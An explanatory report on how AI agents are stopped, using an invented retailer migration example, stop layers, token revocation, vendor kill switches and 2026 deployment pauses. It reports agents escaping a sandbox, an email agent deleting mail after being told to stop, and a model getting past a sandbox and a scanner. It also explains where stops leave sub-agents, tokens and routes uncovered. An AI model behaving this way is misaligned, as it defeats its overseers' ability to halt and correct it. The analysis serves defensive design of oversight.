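# Kill switches and deployment blocks for AI agents: what they control, who holds them, and how wrong interventions are handled

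## AI agents, emergency stops and deployment blocks: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model plus the program that runs it, its tools and its credentials, acting over many steps on a task that someone has set. A kill switch is a control that immediately halts a running agent or group of agents. A deployment block is a decision or technical rule that bars anyone from releasing, using or further training a model or agent version until stated conditions are met. Much of this vocabulary comes from machinery, where emergency stops are common. It only partly fits agents because, unlike a lathe, a stopped agent may have started work on other computers that continues without it.

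The subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them.

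### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the controlling program. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps its state, resumes work and produces effects outside itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also includes memory, which is whatever the agent stores and can read later.

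The distinction between model and program matters most to anyone who wants to stop an agent. When a model "sends an email", it only produces text requesting the email, and the program that holds the mail account sends it. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how dangerous systems are halted, Perez (2026) argues that a model's written objection to its own shutdown therefore has no effect unless the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model writes. Perez adds that a deployed system usually has several such programs, which different companies may run.

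Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an AI agent use an account or service. When an employee leaves, the employer takes back their badge and disables their login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes withdrawing an agent's access as harder than this, and lists reasons to withdraw it that don't arise with a departing employee, including a changed prompt, a removed tool and tampered memory.

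In an invented example, an online retailer keeps four million customer records on an old server, and on a Friday evening an engineer tells an agent to move them to a new one. The agent has credentials for both machines. It starts a copying program on the new server and launches a second agent (a sub-agent) to compare the copies with the originals. It also schedules a task to point the retailer's website at the new server at 6 a.m. As each batch of records passes the comparison, the website begins saving changes for those customers on the new server only. The engineer closes the chat window and goes home. At 2 a.m., with 2.4 million records copied, a monitor (software that reviews an agent's activity and raises alerts or intervenes) halts the agent because a bulk transfer of personal data at night resembles theft.

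Neither server now has a complete, up-to-date set of customer records. The old server's records for the first 2.4 million customers may be out of date, and the new server lacks records for the other 1.6 million.

The engineer closed the chat window expecting the agent to keep working, and it did. Zhu and Wang (2026) write in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that long-running agents "routinely outlive the interaction that launched them", because a single task can leave behind remote subtasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials passed on to others. If the monitor's halt ended only the agent's own process, the copying program may still be running, and the six o'clock task is still scheduled to send the website to a server with more than a third of its customers missing. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, also warns that halting an agent under test may not stop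 everything it started, and adds that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo changes the agent has made to another organisation's system or take back information it has sent out.

### Emergency stop, orderly shutdown, dead man's switch

An ordinary shutdown stops a machine in an orderly sequence and leaves it undamaged. An emergency stop halts it as fast as possible, even if that wrecks the equipment, and a panicking operator or an untrained passer-by must be able to use it. Under the international standard ISO 13850, which Perez cites, a single human action triggers the emergency stop, which overrides every other function. EU law requires most machinery to have at least one such device, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*. The exceptions are portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and those on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk.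 On some machines, the button stays down until someone pulls it out again. This is a latched stop, meaning it stays in force until an authorised party releases it.

Emergency stops are designed on the principle that protecting people matters more than protecting the machine. But cutting the power immediately is not safe for every machine. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and an abrupt loss of power can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a written sequence. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, also distinguishes between a stop that removes power immediately and one that first brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power.

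The retailer's agent is more like the chemical plant than the lathe, because an abrupt halt damages the customer data it was meant to protect. An orderly shutdown would finish the current batch, cancel the six o'clock task, record which server holds the valid entry for each customer, and then end the agent. That takes minutes, and if the agent really were stealing the data, it could steal more in that time. No general rule settles whether to halt the agent abruptly or shut it down in order, because the right choice depends on what the agent is doing at that moment, and the person or monitor ordering the stop often lacks this information.

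Open access is also hard to reproduce for AI agents. Anyone standing next to an escalator can press its stop button, but an agent running on a rented server has nobody nearby to stop it. Perez gives the example of an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child, who can see the danger but has no account on the system and no way to stop it.

A dead man's switch stops a machine when a person ceases to act, whereas an emergency stop requires a person to act. Walk-behind lawnmowers sold in the United States since 1982 must stop their blades within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. Train drivers hold down a pedal or lever for the same reason. The switch can fail if something other than an attentive person keeps it pressed. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped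 body held the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore also require the driver to respond at intervals.

A software equivalent is a credential that expires unless a controller keeps renewing it. If the controller disappears, the agent's access expires automatically. This arrangement can also be built backwards. Lu describes a program configured to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent triggers new activity.

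### Five actions that share one name

Writers use "kill switch" for different things. TechTarget, a technology publisher, includes a manual button, a hard stop that cuts connections and revokes keys, a quarantine that suspends one session, and circuit breakers that trip automatically at a limit such as a spending cap. This list mixes the triggers for a stop with its effects. Grouping stops by effect alone gives five actions, which differ mainly in what they leave running.

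| Action | What it halts | What may carry on | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A single tool call, such as deleting a table | The agent, perhaps by another route | Approve the call or change the rule |
| Pause a session | The agent's next steps, with its state kept | Programs it has already started | Resume after review |
| Terminate the agent | The agent's own process | Programs, sub-agents and scheduled tasks | Start a new agent, from saved state if there is any |
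| Revoke access | Use of whatever the credential opened | Work that a service has already accepted | Issue new credentials |
| Block a deployment | Release, use or further training of a version | Other versions, and running copies the block does not cover | Lift the block once its conditions hold |

If the monitor had paused the retailer's agent, someone could have checked with the engineer and let the agent continue from record 2,400,001. Terminating the agent loses any unsaved working state, and a replacement must first work out where the original stopped. Revoking the agent's credentials leaves the model able to produce text, but its requests to the two servers fail. Blocking the deployment is of little use during the incident at two in the morning, but it is the right tool if the engineers find that this version of the agent mishandles databases generally and want no one else to run it.

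The literature disagrees most plainly about revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal and technical architecture for controlling agents, says that withdrawing one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Zhu and Wang are more cautious about access-token revocation as it commonly works. In their account, it establishes that one named token no longer grants access, but leaves open what happens to derived credentials and to work already under way. Both can be right, since revoking a credential invalidates the ones derived from it only if the system was built to do so.

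Each action also has a scope, which is how much it halts: one request, one session, one agent, a fleet of agents, a customer's whole account or every use of a model. Users often cannot choose the scope. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Undocumented stop controls may exist, but they would be of little help to an operator who had to look for one during an incident.

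Even a documented control may do less than its name suggests. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, spells out what an operator reasonably expects:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that the operator rejects never happens.
- Resuming a run does not repeat work already done.
- After a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

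Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents against these expectations, and none fully met them. He claims that the controls provide weaker guarantees than their names and documentation lead people to assume, though he does not call the gaps bugs. The tests used small programs with no language model, so a better-behaved model would not close the gaps.

### Wrong stops and missed stops

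A wrong stop, or false positive, halts an agent that was doing nothing that called for one. A missed stop, or false negative, is the failure to halt an agent that should have been halted. The retailer's case is a wrong stop, since the engineer had ordered the transfer. It would have been a missed stop if the agent had run short of disk space and begun deleting records from the old server before the sub-agent had checked the copies, and the monitor had raised no alarm.

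Whether a stop was wrong depends on what the agent was doing, not on the damage the stop causes. Halting the agent in the middle of those deletions would be correct even though it leaves the records split between two machines. A wrong stop may do no damage if it falls between two tasks.

Even a simple stop button can go unused in an emergency or be pressed when there isn't one, and making it easier to find makes both rescues and pranks more likely. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had chosen not to publicise its escalator buttons, because a prank stop can throw riders off their feet.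 It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The available counts for AI systems mostly record missed stops. Perez had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he retained, nobody stopped the system, though in some of these no stop was feasible. The more important limitation is that a collection of harms will rarely include a harmless agent that someone halted for no reason, so the figure cannot show whether missed stops or wrong stops are more common.

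### Failing closed and failing open

Controls can also break, so a designer has to decide in advance what the agent does when it receives no signal from the control. A control fails closed if the agent does not act without a permission signal, and fails open if the agent carries on until it receives a stop signal.

Industrial systems tend to fail closed. In a common design for process plants, loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. Emergency buttons are wired on the same principle. Current flows through the circuit during normal operation, so a broken wire stops the machine. The drawback is that this happens even when nothing else is wrong. TechTarget recommends that agents likewise enter a locked or limited mode whenever they lose their connection to the control system.

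The choice between failing closed and failing open determines which error a fault will cause. Suppose the retailer's network loses contact with the monitor for ten minutes. An agent that fails closed halts, leaving the customers' records divided between two servers. An agent that fails open keeps copying or deleting records; the copying is harmless, but the deletions may not be. The retailer can set a different rule for each action. It could let copying continue without a signal but require a live one for every deletion, because an extra copy is easy to remove and a lost record may be impossible to restore.

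## What a stop must reach: processes, credentials, queued work and sub-agents

A stop signal can reach an agent intact and still halt only part of its work. In the retailer's case, the operator also has to find and stop whatever the agent had started or scheduled, sometimes in software that belongs to another company.

### Telling an agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message, but the agent may keep running. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, messaged OpenClaw to stop, but it went on deleting her email (Fortune, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that she ran on her own computer and instructed through a chat app.

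Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the chat, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent ran one deletion command after another. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she killed the processes there.

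Nearly everything known about the episode comes from Yue. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists it as her report, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) acknowledges that the episode might not be real.

If her account is true, the agent started deleting without approval and continued after she told it to stop. Her explanation fits the first failure. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, the program condenses the earlier part, a process developers call compaction. Yue wrote that her large inbox triggered compaction and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. Tom's Hardware describes the same mechanism and adds that the instruction would have survived if OpenClaw had kept it in its memory file. This explanation is plausible but unproven. In a reply that appears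 in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out yet.

The second failure is more likely to have come from how OpenClaw sorts incoming messages than from compaction, because Yue's stop messages were the newest text in the chat. The program compares each message with a fixed list of stop phrases. If the whole message matches, the program itself aborts the run. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. Yue never sent "stop" on its own. PC Gamer reproduces a reply telling her that doing so would have aborted the run, and that she should repeat the word if several tasks were queued.

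Within days, OpenClaw (2026) issued a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks at the end. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the resemblance to her messages is probably not a coincidence. By October 2026, all three of her messages were on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

According to the same documentation, a message that matches no phrase is normally added to the run the next time the program calls the model. A deletion already in progress therefore continues, and the model may choose another after reading the message. Users can change a setting so that any new message aborts the run. They can also make messages wait until the run has finished, which would make a typed stop useless. The February version may have differed in these details.

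A stop phrase works without the model's cooperation, but the user has to know the phrase. The developers kept the rule that the phrase must be the entire message, so a user who types "stop, you're deleting my email" only sends text to the model and doesn't trigger an abort. Aborting on any message that contains "stop" would wrongly end the run when a user types "stop including newsletters in the summary".

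### The layers of a stop

Killing the processes worked for Yue because the agent ran on a computer she could get to. A larger agent's work is spread over several systems, and the operator has to halt and check each one.

| Layer | What halts it | What continues if the stop misses it | How to confirm the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's next call | Blocking the agent's access to the model | New decisions and new actions | The gateway or model provider logs refusals and no further replies |
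| The running process | Ending it on its own machine | Retries, and calls to any other model it can use | The process is absent from the machine and stays absent |
| Commands already issued | Cancelling them in the system that executes them | Copying, deletion or payment, to completion | That system lists no such job |
| Access tokens | Revoking them and refusing renewals | Use of the account by anything that holds a token | The service refuses a test request |
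| Network routes | Blocking the machine's or agent's connections | Traffic by any route still open | Test connections fail and traffic ceases |
| Scheduled and queued jobs | Deleting the schedule entries and emptying the queues | Work that starts minutes or days later | The schedule and queues are empty when checked again |
| Sub-agents | Cancelling each one and everything below it | The delegated work, and perhaps new sub-agents | The number stopped equals the number started |
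| Copies | Blocking the agent's identity or version on every machine | The same behaviour somewhere else | A search of all machines finds none |

Blocking the model's next call prevents new decisions, because a model does nothing between calls, but it doesn't stop software that can run without the model. The retailer's copying program, for example, reads each record and writes it to the new server without calling a model.

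Ending the agent's process stops the program that calls the model and carries out its requests. However, if a database has already accepted a command to delete 10,000 records, it will often finish deleting them, because it may not check whether the program that sent the command is still running. The operator has to cancel the command in the database, which may leave only some of the records deleted. A later section covers how to repair this.

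OpenClaw has a similar gap within one product. According to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, stopping a parent agent also stops its sub-agents' ordinary commands, but commands deliberately started in the background keep running. The documented way for a user to end a background command is to ask the agent to kill it, so this part of the stop again depends on the model doing as the user asks.

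Several OpenClaw controls with similar names stop different amounts of work. Typing "/stop" in the chat aborts the session's work, clears its queues and cancels its active sub-agents. If other software sends the ordinary chat-abort command without naming a particular run, the sub-agents keep running. The session-wide abort command sends the sub-agents a stop request, but it clears queued messages only if the sender adds an extra setting. An operator who has learned one of these controls could easily assume that another stops more than it does.

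Queued and scheduled work is easy to overlook because nothing is running when the operator looks. In the retailer's case, stopping the agent but missing the scheduled task could be worse than not stopping the agent at all. Suppose the agent began copying at 8 p.m. and had copied 2.4 million records by 2 a.m. At that rate, it would finish the remaining 1.6 million at 6 a.m., just as the scheduled task switches the website to the new server. If the operator stops the copying at 2 a.m. but overlooks the scheduled task, the website will switch to a server missing 1.6 million customers' records, which would have been there if the operator had not intervened.

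Sub-agents make a session harder to stop. By default, an OpenClaw session can have five active sub-agents, and sub-agents can launch others to a depth of five. If every level filled up, one session would have 3,905 sub-agents below it. A home computer would probably run out of memory long before that, but even a few dozen are too many for someone to find and stop by hand. They also keep running when the parent finishes normally or reaches its time limit, and only an explicit stop cancels them.

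Killing the whole program, as Yue did, has another weakness in the October version. OpenClaw treats a sudden kill as an interruption, so unfinished sub-agents can resume where they left off when the program restarts, provided it can confirm that the person who authorised the work still has permission. Sub-agents cancelled by an explicit stop do not resume. A user who kills the program should therefore either revoke the permission before restarting it or send the stop command afterwards. On company servers, separate software often restarts killed processes automatically, which a later section covers.

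The operator then has to check whether the stop worked. OpenClaw's "/stop" command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and it reports an incomplete cancellation as an error. The documentation warns that cleanup may be unfinished even after a request is acknowledged, and that sub-agents counted as active may not be live. Old runs can drop out of the count after two hours or more if the program cannot verify that anything still owns them.

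The best evidence therefore comes from the systems the agent was acting on. The retailer's operator can watch the new server for ten minutes to see whether more customer records arrive. This catches a copying program that nobody listed, but not a task scheduled for six o'clock.

The order of the steps also matters, because a parent agent that is still running may replace the sub-agents an operator cancels. It is usually better to cut off the sources of new work first, by stopping the parent and refusing new tokens, and then clear the queues and look for what remains.

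### When the process is dead but the token is valid

An access token is a temporary digital pass that an authorization server issues to a program. The program attaches it to its requests so that other services will accept them. Killing the program does not cancel tokens it has passed on or that its sub-agents have obtained for themselves.

Suppose the retailer's sub-agent runs on a separate machine and has just received a token valid for 60 minutes when an operator kills the main agent's process at 2 a.m. The copying program keeps delivering records, the sub-agent keeps checking them, and the website keeps moving the checked customers to the new server. At 3 a.m. the token expires, and the servers reject the sub-agent's next request. By then another 400,000 customers have moved, leaving 2.8 million with their latest details on the new server only. The operator saw the main process disappear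 and may have spent that hour believing that everything had stopped.

Even the 60-minute limit holds only if the sub-agent cannot renew its access. Many systems also issue a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. If the sub-agent has one and nobody disables it, the sub-agent can get another hour at minute 59. A service may also check the token only when a connection opens, in which case one opened at minute 59 can stay in use after the token expires.

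One remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. If tokens last five minutes and renewals are refused from minute 0, at most about 33,000 more customers would move. The sub-agent's access expires even if no one knows it exists. But every agent must renew its token at least twelve times an hour, and if the authorization server fails for longer than five minutes, all of them lose access, including those working properly.

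A revocation list instead cancels particular tokens before they expire. The issuer adds a token to the list, and each service refuses any token on it. If the operator revokes the sub-agent's token at minute 3 and the database servers fetch a new list every ten minutes, access ends by minute 13 at the latest. In that worst case, about 87,000 more customers have moved. The servers could avoid the delay by checking with the issuer on every request, but then every request would depend on the issuer's server.

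Revoking a token has no effect on a service that doesn't check for revocation. A service can often verify a token from its digital signature and expiry time alone, without contacting the issuer, and it will then accept a revoked token until the token expires. The operator must also revoke the right token, since revoking the main agent's token might leave a sub-agent's token valid.

The operator could also block the sub-agent at a gateway, a server that its requests pass through. If the operator adds the sub-agent's identity to the gateway's block list at minute 3, its next request fails, but about 20,000 more customers have already moved by then. The token is still valid, so the sub-agent could continue by any route that avoids the gateway. A gateway that handles only requests to the model would not block the sub-agent's requests to the database.

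These methods work well together because they fail in different circumstances. Blocking at the gateway is fast but covers only traffic that passes through it. Revocation works at services beyond the gateway if they check for it. Short token lifetimes limit the damage from forgotten tokens.

### Choosing how much to stop

A stop may be too narrow to reach every copy of an agent, or so broad that it halts agents that were doing nothing wrong. Suppose the retailer has three copies of the database agent, each moving a different set of records, and thirty other agents that answer customers' questions. If one copy starts deleting unverified records, stopping only that copy leaves two others running with the same instructions and perhaps the same fault. Stopping every agent in the company would halt those two as well, but customers would get no answers until someone turned the customer-service agents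 back on.

Which agents an operator can block separately depends on how the company assigned identities. If all 33 agents log in with one shared account, the operator cannot revoke the access of the three database agents without cutting off the other 30. If every agent and sub-agent has its own identity, the operator can block just one, but has to know the identity of every other agent that needs stopping. The retailer would do best with separate identities and a group label that lets the operator block all three database agents in one action.

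OpenClaw's documentation describes one such compromise. When the program cannot establish which session a sub-agent belongs to, it leaves the sub-agent alone and reports that it found the run but did not kill it. When cancelling a group, it reports such cases and continues with the others. This protects another session's work from a wrong stop, but the sub-agent the user wanted to stop may keep running. Reporting the failure is essential because it lets the user investigate.

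Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, made a related criticism of kill switches in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He said the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. He is right that a stop button does not supply this information. But an operator can pause all three database agents first, then find out which ones are faulty and release the rest. This is a good approach only if pausing the agents does little damage, which is not true of an agent halfway through moving a customer database.

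### What three commercial products stop

MuleSoft, Okta and CrowdStrike each sell what they call a kill switch for agents. MuleSoft makes software that connects a company's systems, Okta manages logins, and CrowdStrike sells security software for company computers. Each kill switch works at the layer its vendor already controlled. The table is based on the vendors' own documentation and announcements, not on independent tests.

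| | MuleSoft | Okta | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Requests to a model from one agent identity | New access tokens for an agent | An agent's execution at a gateway, its relaunch on chosen machines, and its access to the company network |
| Who triggers it | A person, after reviewing flagged activity | An administrator, in three manual steps | An authorised administrator |
| What may continue | Programs that need no model, and model requests by other routes | Use of existing tokens until they expire or someone revokes them | Processes on the agent's machine |
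| Advertised or planned beyond this | Stops for one request, one session or a whole tenant | Automatic triggers | Termination on the agent's own machine |
| How to reverse it | "Restore Model Access" in the console | No steps in the support article | No steps in the announcement |

MuleSoft advertises a broader kill switch than its product documentation describes. In a blog post announcing the feature's general availability, MuleSoft claims that operators can stop a single request, a session, an agent or an entire tenant (everything belonging to one customer organisation). It also claims that a stop takes effect simultaneously at every model proxy, a gateway between agents and a model. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the product documentation, describes only the blocking of an agent's identity. The block works only at proxies where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, and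 only on gateways that customers manage themselves. If the retailer has four model proxies and applied the policy to three, the agent can still reach a model through the fourth.

MuleSoft's documented kill switch reads the agent's identity from its token and compares it, character by character, with a block list, so a sub-agent with a different identity would pass. A second policy flags suspicious activity, but nobody has to act on a flag, and the product quarantines nothing without human review. If the second policy reads a different part of the token, the operator may quarantine an identity that doesn't match the one the kill switch reads, so MuleSoft tells administrators to configure the two identically.

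Okta's kill switch is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. According to Okta, the agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them. In the 60-minute example, this would prevent the sub-agent from renewing its access if it got its tokens from that server, but it could still use its existing token until the 60 minutes ended. Disabling the server would also cut off any other applications that rely on it.

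According to Okta's support article, nothing triggers the switch automatically yet, though automatic triggers are on the company's roadmap. For now, Okta advises customers who want a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person who responds. At 2 a.m., the speed of the stop would depend on how soon the retailer's administrator woke up and found those instructions.

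CrowdStrike's product, the newest of the three, went on sale on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike advertises that a defender can end an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again and cut off its network access, and calls the product "available today". But according to the same announcement, the software stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the computer the agent runs on, so the ability to end the agent's process there was not yet available at launch.

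On 1 September, SiliconANGLE reported that the gateway was in pre-beta testing, with general release planned for the following quarter. The company intended it to check every call that agents make to AI models and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It would control more than a model proxy does, because it could also refuse requests to use tools. It still might not cover a program such as the retailer's copier, which connects directly to two databases. The company's summary of the launch (CrowdStrike, 2026) is more modest than its announcement. It describes quick control over access to AI models and a "foundation" for coordinated containment of agents.

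The most distinctive part of CrowdStrike's offer is preventing relaunch, which matters because users or other programs often restart a stopped agent. The block applies to a particular machine or group of machines, so a copy on another machine could still start. The block presumably wouldn't work on a rented server without CrowdStrike's software.

Other vendors advertise similar controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists Straiker, whose product can suspend an agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and JetStream Security, whose product disables individual agents while others keep running. A product from Trust3 AI can also stop an agent automatically when its security score falls too low.

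MuleSoft, which makes the strongest claims about reversal, says in a blog post that one "Restore" command returns an agent to its exact state before the stop, without anyone repairing data manually. The company argues that operators should therefore act early on a suspicion, because a wrong stop would cause a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of cleanup. This is a good argument for an agent that answers questions, since it can take the next question when its access returns.

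That argument is a bad one in the case of the retailer's agent. Restoring access to the model takes seconds, but the documented control does not pause other systems in the meantime. If the block lasts from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m., the scheduled task will have switched the website to the new server at 6 a.m., and customers may have placed orders there. The agent would resume with a plan based on the situation at 2 a.m. Before restoring its access, the operator would have to check both servers and tell the agent what had changed.

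## Deployment blocks: holding back a model or withdrawing access to it

After the retailer's agent is stopped, someone still has to decide whether anyone should use that version again. AI developers face the same question about whole models. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held models back in 2026, and in one case Anthropic decided to do so before the model existed.

### Five places to put a block

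A developer can hold a model back at any point from the plan to train it to its sale and beyond.

| Point | Evidence that leads to the block | What keeps running | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Misbehaviour by earlier models, or weak security around the training computers | Existing models, and often smaller training runs | Secured training systems and good behaviour in the smaller runs |
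| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model, or misbehaviour in a small trial | Older models inside the company | Safeguards that catch the earlier failures |
| Before public release | Failed tests, or a dangerous ability that existing safeguards don't cover | The previous public version, and perhaps internal use | Better safeguards, or a replacement version |
| During a gradual rollout | Misuse or faults among the first users | Access for users already admitted | Enough trouble-free use to admit the next group |
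| After release | Harm or faults in ordinary use | Other versions, and copies outside the developer's control | A corrected version, if there is one |

Blocks before training rest on the weakest evidence, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. It would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training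 a new AI model*, 2026).

The same announcement covered models that Anthropic had already trained. The company had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and suspended the general release of new ones. It also introduced a rule that when a model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable. The wait allows time for testing, but it ends after 14 days whatever the tests find.

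A gradual rollout is a block that the developer lifts for one group at a time. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, this way in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions restricted to a small group of trusted testers because it had rated the model "critical" for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

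Withdrawing a released model is the most disruptive block because customers have built systems on that model. If the retailer's thirty customer-service agents run on the same model as its database agents, they will all stop working unless the retailer can move them to another model. Withdrawal is much easier when the only users are the developer's own staff.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its own staff's access to a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use. About two months before publishing that account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

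Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked for entries on the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its entry publicly. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way past it and said in its comments to the user that it meant to do so.

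A control that judges one action at a time can miss behaviour like this, since each step may look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards to assess the whole sequence of actions. It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them. Summer Yue's email agent may also have failed this way when it lost her instruction to wait. OpenAI made it easier for users to see what a session had done, and built a monitor that pauses the session when the model appears to be bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

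The monitor alerts the user, who examines the session and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A wrong stop therefore pauses the run until the user looks, but doesn't end it. The drawback is that the user is also waiting for the result, and so may dismiss an alarm too readily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this risk, although it concerns training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for too long. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

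OpenAI put a similar monitor on GPT-6 Astra, but not every customer can override it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that people using ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, may be asked to review a paused action before continuing. When other software uses the model through the API, the task stops. An agent like the retailer's, running overnight through the API, would therefore be stopped without a chance for anyone to review the action and let it continue.

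Before restoring access to the long-horizon model, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. It had made the safeguards cautious at first and was still tuning them to interrupt less.

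This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards improved, but it doesn't show by how much, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of episodes, the catch rate or the number of wrong pauses. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original misconduct, because the model's behaviour varies by chance and the reconstruction is imperfect. The severity ratings also look lenient. In one case the monitor missed, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command happened to time out before it took effect.

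### OpenAI's pauses from July to November

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down the container service it used for training the same day because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The shutdown began its response to the Hugging Face incident.

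OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the blocks that followed. The company first halted every run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

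OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. This often involves giving an unfinished model tools it could misuse. Other research continued, and the company prioritised safety and alignment work in the move to the secured systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

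When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

The published evidence from that time is about Astra, but the held run was for a future version of it. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given an extremely hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried this in 56 percent of tests with its usual safeguards removed, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging for Astra but is weaker support for restarting the run, because more reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves.

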